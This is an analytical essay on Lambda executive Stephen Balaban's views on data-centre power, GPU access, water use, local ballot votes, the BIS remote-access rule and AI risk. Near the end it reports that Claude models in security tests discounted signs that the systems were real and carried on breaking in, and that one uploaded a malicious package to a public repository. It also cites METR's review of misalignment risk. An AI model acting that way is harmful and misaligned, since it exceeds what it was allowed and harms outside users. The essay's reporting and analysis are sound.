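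On-site generation could spare other electricity customers some of the cost of new power lines. It doesn't remove the pollution from burning gas, and a data centre that keeps a grid connection for emergencies still needs the utility to reserve capacity for it. It also doesn't end local opposition, and by late 2026 voters in many American towns were opposing data centres. Balaban's argument is reasonable when a rule only protects a utility's monopoly, but weaker when the rule protects people who live nearby.

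Someone can want both faster approval for power stations and outside audits of AI developers, so none of this amounts to opposition to AI safety law.

The November hosts also asked whether GPU clouds might make people in other countries as rich as telephone networks had. Balaban doubted it, saying that AI data centres lack the local monopoly that telephone and electricity companies benefit from. He also questioned whether very large AI projects outside the United States and China would succeed, and said that Lambda was focusing on North America.

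Those doubts are compatible with broad access to compute if access means being able to rent it. Balaban had told TBPN in May that Lambda could rent out slices of a 16,000-GPU cluster for as little as 15 minutes, while other clouds wanted three-year contracts. At $2.49 an hour, 15 minutes on one H100 costs 62 cents. A researcher in Nairobi can use a GPU in Texas, and the distance hardly matters for most work.

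But people who rent depend on the owner and on the owner's government. Lambda's inference customers lost their service at short notice, and the federal rule proposed in 2024 would have subjected foreign customers of American clouds to extra checks. A country might therefore want its own data centre even if the centre lost money. Balaban addressed only whether such projects would succeed as businesses. He also has an interest in the answer, since a failed project abroad would leave more chips and customers for American clouds such as Lambda.

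## A GPU for every person and the argument from past technologies, 2026

Lambda's slogan is "one person, one GPU". Balaban estimated the power this would require in an interview that Investment Reports published on 2 July 2026, two months after he became chief technology officer. A GPU draws roughly a kilowatt, he said, so giving every person one full-time would take a build-out of more than 300 gigawatts. He compared the idea to Apple's early dream of a computer for every person.

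His figure fits the United States, which has about 340 million people. Robert Brooks told The Deep View about a larger goal of a GPU for every person on the planet, over "decades or potentially centuries". The last column of the table uses 2.4 kilowatts per GPU, the capacity at Lambda's Kansas City site.

| Who gets a GPU | Power at 1 kW each | Electricity per year | Power at 2.4 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
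| Everyone on Earth, full-time | 8,200 GW | 72,000 TWh | 19,700 GW |
| Every American, full-time | 340 GW | 2,980 TWh | 816 GW |
| Every American, two hours a day | 28 GW | 250 TWh | 68 GW |

All the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Running a GPU full-time for every American would use six times as much, or about two-thirds of what American power stations now generate. Even at one kilowatt each, Lambda's target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 would supply 3 million people, under 1% of the US population.

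At $30,000 each, the 340 million chips would also cost about $10 trillion. *AI Infrastructure* (Vickery, 2026) cites an estimate of $5 trillion for all the digital infrastructure and power that AI will need.

Balaban compares the build-out with the spread of household appliances in the 1950s and of air conditioning later. American electricity generation more than doubled during the 1950s, so proportional growth on this scale has happened before, but it took far less new generation then because the grid was much smaller.

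Few people would need a GPU all day, though. A personal computer sits idle most of the time because its owner can't easily lend it out, but a cloud company can pass a GPU to the next customer within minutes. Customers who each used one for two hours a day would need a twelfth of the power if their use were spread evenly, and somewhat more if they all logged on in the afternoon. The estimate could also be too low, because one GPU each might not be enough if neural software replaces ordinary programs, as Balaban expects, or if people leave AI agents working overnight.

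### Shortages and gluts

Balaban told Investment Reports that the industry has only one bottleneck at a time, which keeps changing. In 2023 it was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. By 2026 it was "land, power, and shell", meaning data centres that are ready to take servers. Electricians and plumbers were scarce in some places, generators were slow to arrive, and construction often depended on a creditworthy customer committing in advance. Memory chips were becoming another constraint.

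If there is power for 100,000 new GPUs but memory for only 60,000, faster grid connections won't add any more. The deregulation Balaban wants would therefore help only until something else ran short. The need for a creditworthy customer also makes his slogan harder to fulfil, because a graduate student can't sign a long contract for a whole data centre as Microsoft can.

There is good evidence that compute was scarce in 2026. In *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*, Burch and Margulies (2026) call it the main bottleneck to serving demand for AI. As their title indicates, they still expect many of the companies that rent out compute to fail.

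A data centre ordered during today's shortage may not pay for itself. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, has described hourly GPU prices swinging between $1 and $8. Ignoring other costs, a $30,000 H100 that customers use 80% of the time earns back its price in just over six months at $8 an hour. At $1 it takes more than four years, and Nvidia would probably have released three or four newer generations by then.

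When the interviewer asked what Lambda would look like if compute became abundant, Balaban replied that compute was becoming a utility and that investors were starting to treat data centres like power plants. He also recommended Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. The book is an odd source of reassurance, because Perez describes an investment frenzy that ends in a crash before the technology spreads widely. On that pattern, compute could become cheap for everyone just after many of its investors had lost their money.

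A crash would also leave less behind than earlier ones. Railway lines and fibre-optic cables stayed useful for decades after their first owners went bankrupt. A failed neocloud's buildings and power connections might too, but its GPUs would be out of date within a few years.

### Water, jobs and local votes

By the summer of 2026, local opposition was also limiting the construction of data centres. Balaban discussed it on TBPN on 31 August, in an episode whose notes still called him chief executive. When a host asked about Chinese bot accounts stirring up the debate, he said that whether a claim was true mattered more than who was behind it. The host also mentioned a poll in which net approval of data centres rose by about 30% after people heard that they recycle water. Balaban completely agreed that such context changes minds.

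His main example was cooling. He said the vast majority of new AI data centres use a closed loop with a dry cooler. Water carries heat from the chips to outdoor radiators cooled by fans, then returns to the chips. Older data centres often use evaporative cooling, which removes heat by turning water into vapour, so they have to keep replacing the water.

The physics supports his claim. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 24-megawatt site like Kansas City's, running at full power and cooled entirely by evaporation, would evaporate around 83 million gallons a year. With dry coolers, the same site would need very little water after its cooling system was first filled.

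It is harder to tell how many new sites work this way. A speaker on Latitude Media's *What comes after the data center backlash* also said that newer sites largely use closed loops, but he seems to work in the industry too, and neither he nor Balaban gave a count. The term "closed loop" can also mislead, because the water touching the chips may circulate indefinitely while a separate cooling tower evaporates water to remove heat. A town that wants to know how much water a project will use should ask about the outdoor cooling equipment.

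Balaban suggested dividing any large water figure by 600,000 gallons, roughly what an American consumes indirectly each year. By that measure, the Kansas City data centre with evaporative cooling would use as much water as 139 people. But most indirect consumption is water used to produce food and goods, often elsewhere, whereas a data centre usually draws on the local supply. For the site's neighbours, home water use is probably a more useful comparison. Americans each use about 30,000 gallons a year at home, so the site would use as much water as 2,800 people do at home.

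Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity. Air can cool water only to slightly above the outdoor temperature, while evaporation can cool it further. On hot days a site with dry coolers has to run its fans harder and may need chillers, which work like large refrigerators. The amount of extra electricity depends on the climate and on how warm the chips can safely run, and newer liquid-cooled chips can be cooled with quite warm water. If the increase averaged 10%, the Kansas City site would use an extra 21 million kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 2,000 American homes. Much of that demand would come on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

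Other objections listed in *How to fight a data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) include noise, utility costs and pollution. On costs, Balaban said that places which welcome data centres have lower electricity rates, "as evidenced by a bunch of research", though he didn't name any.

A data centre can lower the fixed costs in residents' electricity rates. Suppose a utility has to recover $100 million a year in fixed costs from sales of a billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents each. If a data centre buys another half a billion kilowatt-hours and needs $20 million a year of new equipment, the cost falls to 8 cents. If it needs $80 million, the cost rises to 12 cents unless the data centre pays the difference. Residents therefore need to see the contract to know whether Balaban is right about their town.

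Balaban said that a data centre would never employ as many people as a car factory or steel mill. Lambda's Kansas City site employed 300 construction workers and has 50 permanent jobs, many of which pay over $100,000. Lambda expects to pay $47 million in property tax there over five years, a substantial sum for a local government. This is about $940 per GPU each year, compared with the roughly $17,000 an H100 can bring in.

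He also wanted faster grid connections, which he called his main policy point. He said on-site gas plants usually run a single turbine and waste its exhaust heat, while combined-cycle plants use that heat to generate more electricity. This was a change of emphasis from November 2025, when he presented on-site gas as Lambda's way around slow utilities.

He expected renewables to solve much of the emissions problem, because solar and storage make up 80% of the new megawatts on the American grid. But that figure measures capacity. Solar panels average perhaps a quarter of their maximum output over a year, and batteries only store electricity. A data centre that runs day and night on one gigawatt would need about four gigawatts of panels, plus storage.

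Balaban accepted that communities should decide, and said that people who own property nearby should have a voice. He predicted that the argument would die down after the elections, and pointed to construction unions that supported data centres.

In *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, Merino (2026) counted 41 November ballot proposals to ban or restrict data centres. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

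These votes are not a fair sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. They also don't show what voters believed about water. But the industry had months to explain itself in those places and still lost, which is stronger evidence against Balaban's view than a poll that adds one favourable fact is for it.

Some opposition probably has little to do with misinformation. *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data center* (Abamu, 2026) describes a Maryland woman who became a leader of the campaign against a project less than a mile from where she had lived. Someone in that position can understand closed-loop cooling and still not want 80 acres of data centre nearby.

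### Compute abroad and the remote-access rule

Balaban told TBPN that it would be a "national tragedy" if opposition at home pushed data centres overseas. He called compute a national strategic asset and said he wanted "patriotic models". He also said that losing access to Anthropic's model Fable while he was writing software with it felt like a power cut, and that going back to another model, Opus, was a big step down.

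This is a good argument against depending on someone else's computers, and people abroad can use it against relying on American cloud providers. It is also an argument for open-weight models, though Balaban did not make that connection.

In November the US government restricted foreign access to computing power through the cloud. Until then its export controls had covered chips but mostly not renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised in 2009 that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment found solid evidence that Chinese companies were doing this in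 Southeast Asia, but much less information about whether they also rented from clouds in the United States.

BIS (2026) said the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, would stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them within or between other countries, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres have 90 days to get a licence for services they already provide, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

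"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. SB 1047's threshold for cluster operators was 100,000 H100s. The new measure largely avoids SB 1047's precision problem, because a chip that runs twice as fast with half as many bits gets the same score either way.

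Neither Balaban nor Lambda appears to have commented on the rule. It should have little direct effect on Lambda, which focuses on North America, because it is aimed at data centres abroad. Chip sellers may affect the company more. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that some sellers have refused to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies. The report did not mention Lambda. A cloud that accepted such a condition would need to know who owned even its smallest customers, which is more than SB 1047 would have required.

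The rule has also pushed chips onto the market. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s have gone up for sale, many meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and that B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month. If that continues, American customers would get cheaper compute, and Lambda would pay less for chips but might also earn less from them.

### AI as one more technology

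Balaban gave his fullest argument about the dangers of AI when an interviewer from Investment Reports asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. He said that every technology brings harms as well as benefits, and that the benefits have been larger. He thinks there is a great deal of evidence against the claim that "this time is different", and that people keep making it because people fear uncertainty.

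His evidence for the benefits was that poor Americans now have refrigeration and electric light, which kings in the 1500s did not. That is true, and it is a strong reply to anyone who thinks new technology usually makes life worse. It is weaker evidence for leaving technology unregulated, and someone could accept everything he said here and still support SB 1047. Refrigerators, cars and nuclear power stations all became safer partly because governments regulated them, and Balaban said that the negative effects "need to be taken care of".

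An average can also obscure harm to some people. One of his examples of a wrongly feared technology was the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds. By making cotton far more profitable, it helped slavery spread across the American South, where the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

Balaban's case against "this time is different" was mostly economic. He described the worry that machines will do all the work, so that labour becomes just another form of capital, and replied that people had said the same about the loom. He argued that economic growth shows AI is a continuation of the computer revolution. The record on jobs supports him so far. But the loom replaced weavers at one task and left them able to learn others, while a system that could do every task better than people would not leave them that option. People can also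 only look back on technologies that humanity survived, so the record would look the same whether the danger was small or people had been lucky.

Looms also don't pursue goals. An AI agent gets a task from a person and works out the steps itself, including steps that nobody thought to forbid. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four of the break-ins by Claude models during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

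Anthropic published this after Balaban's interview, so he could not have considered it. The cases don't show that the models had hidden aims, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and a person's configuration mistake had given the models internet access. But earlier machines such as looms could not look for ways into other systems when they were badly set up, so the comparison with them leaves out the behaviour that worries safety researchers.

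The best recent support for Balaban's calm comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also said that Anthropic's report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

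That reason will not last if models keep improving, and Lambda supplies the compute that helps them improve. METR's judgement is therefore decent evidence that Balaban was right about the models of mid-2026, but poor evidence about later models.

His explanation of the worry does not help much either. He said research shows that people prefer a small, certain harm to an unknown outcome. Many people probably feel this way about AI, but a fear can have a psychological cause and still be correct. Preferring the known harm is also sensible when the unknown outcome might be permanent, because people who wait can change their minds later.
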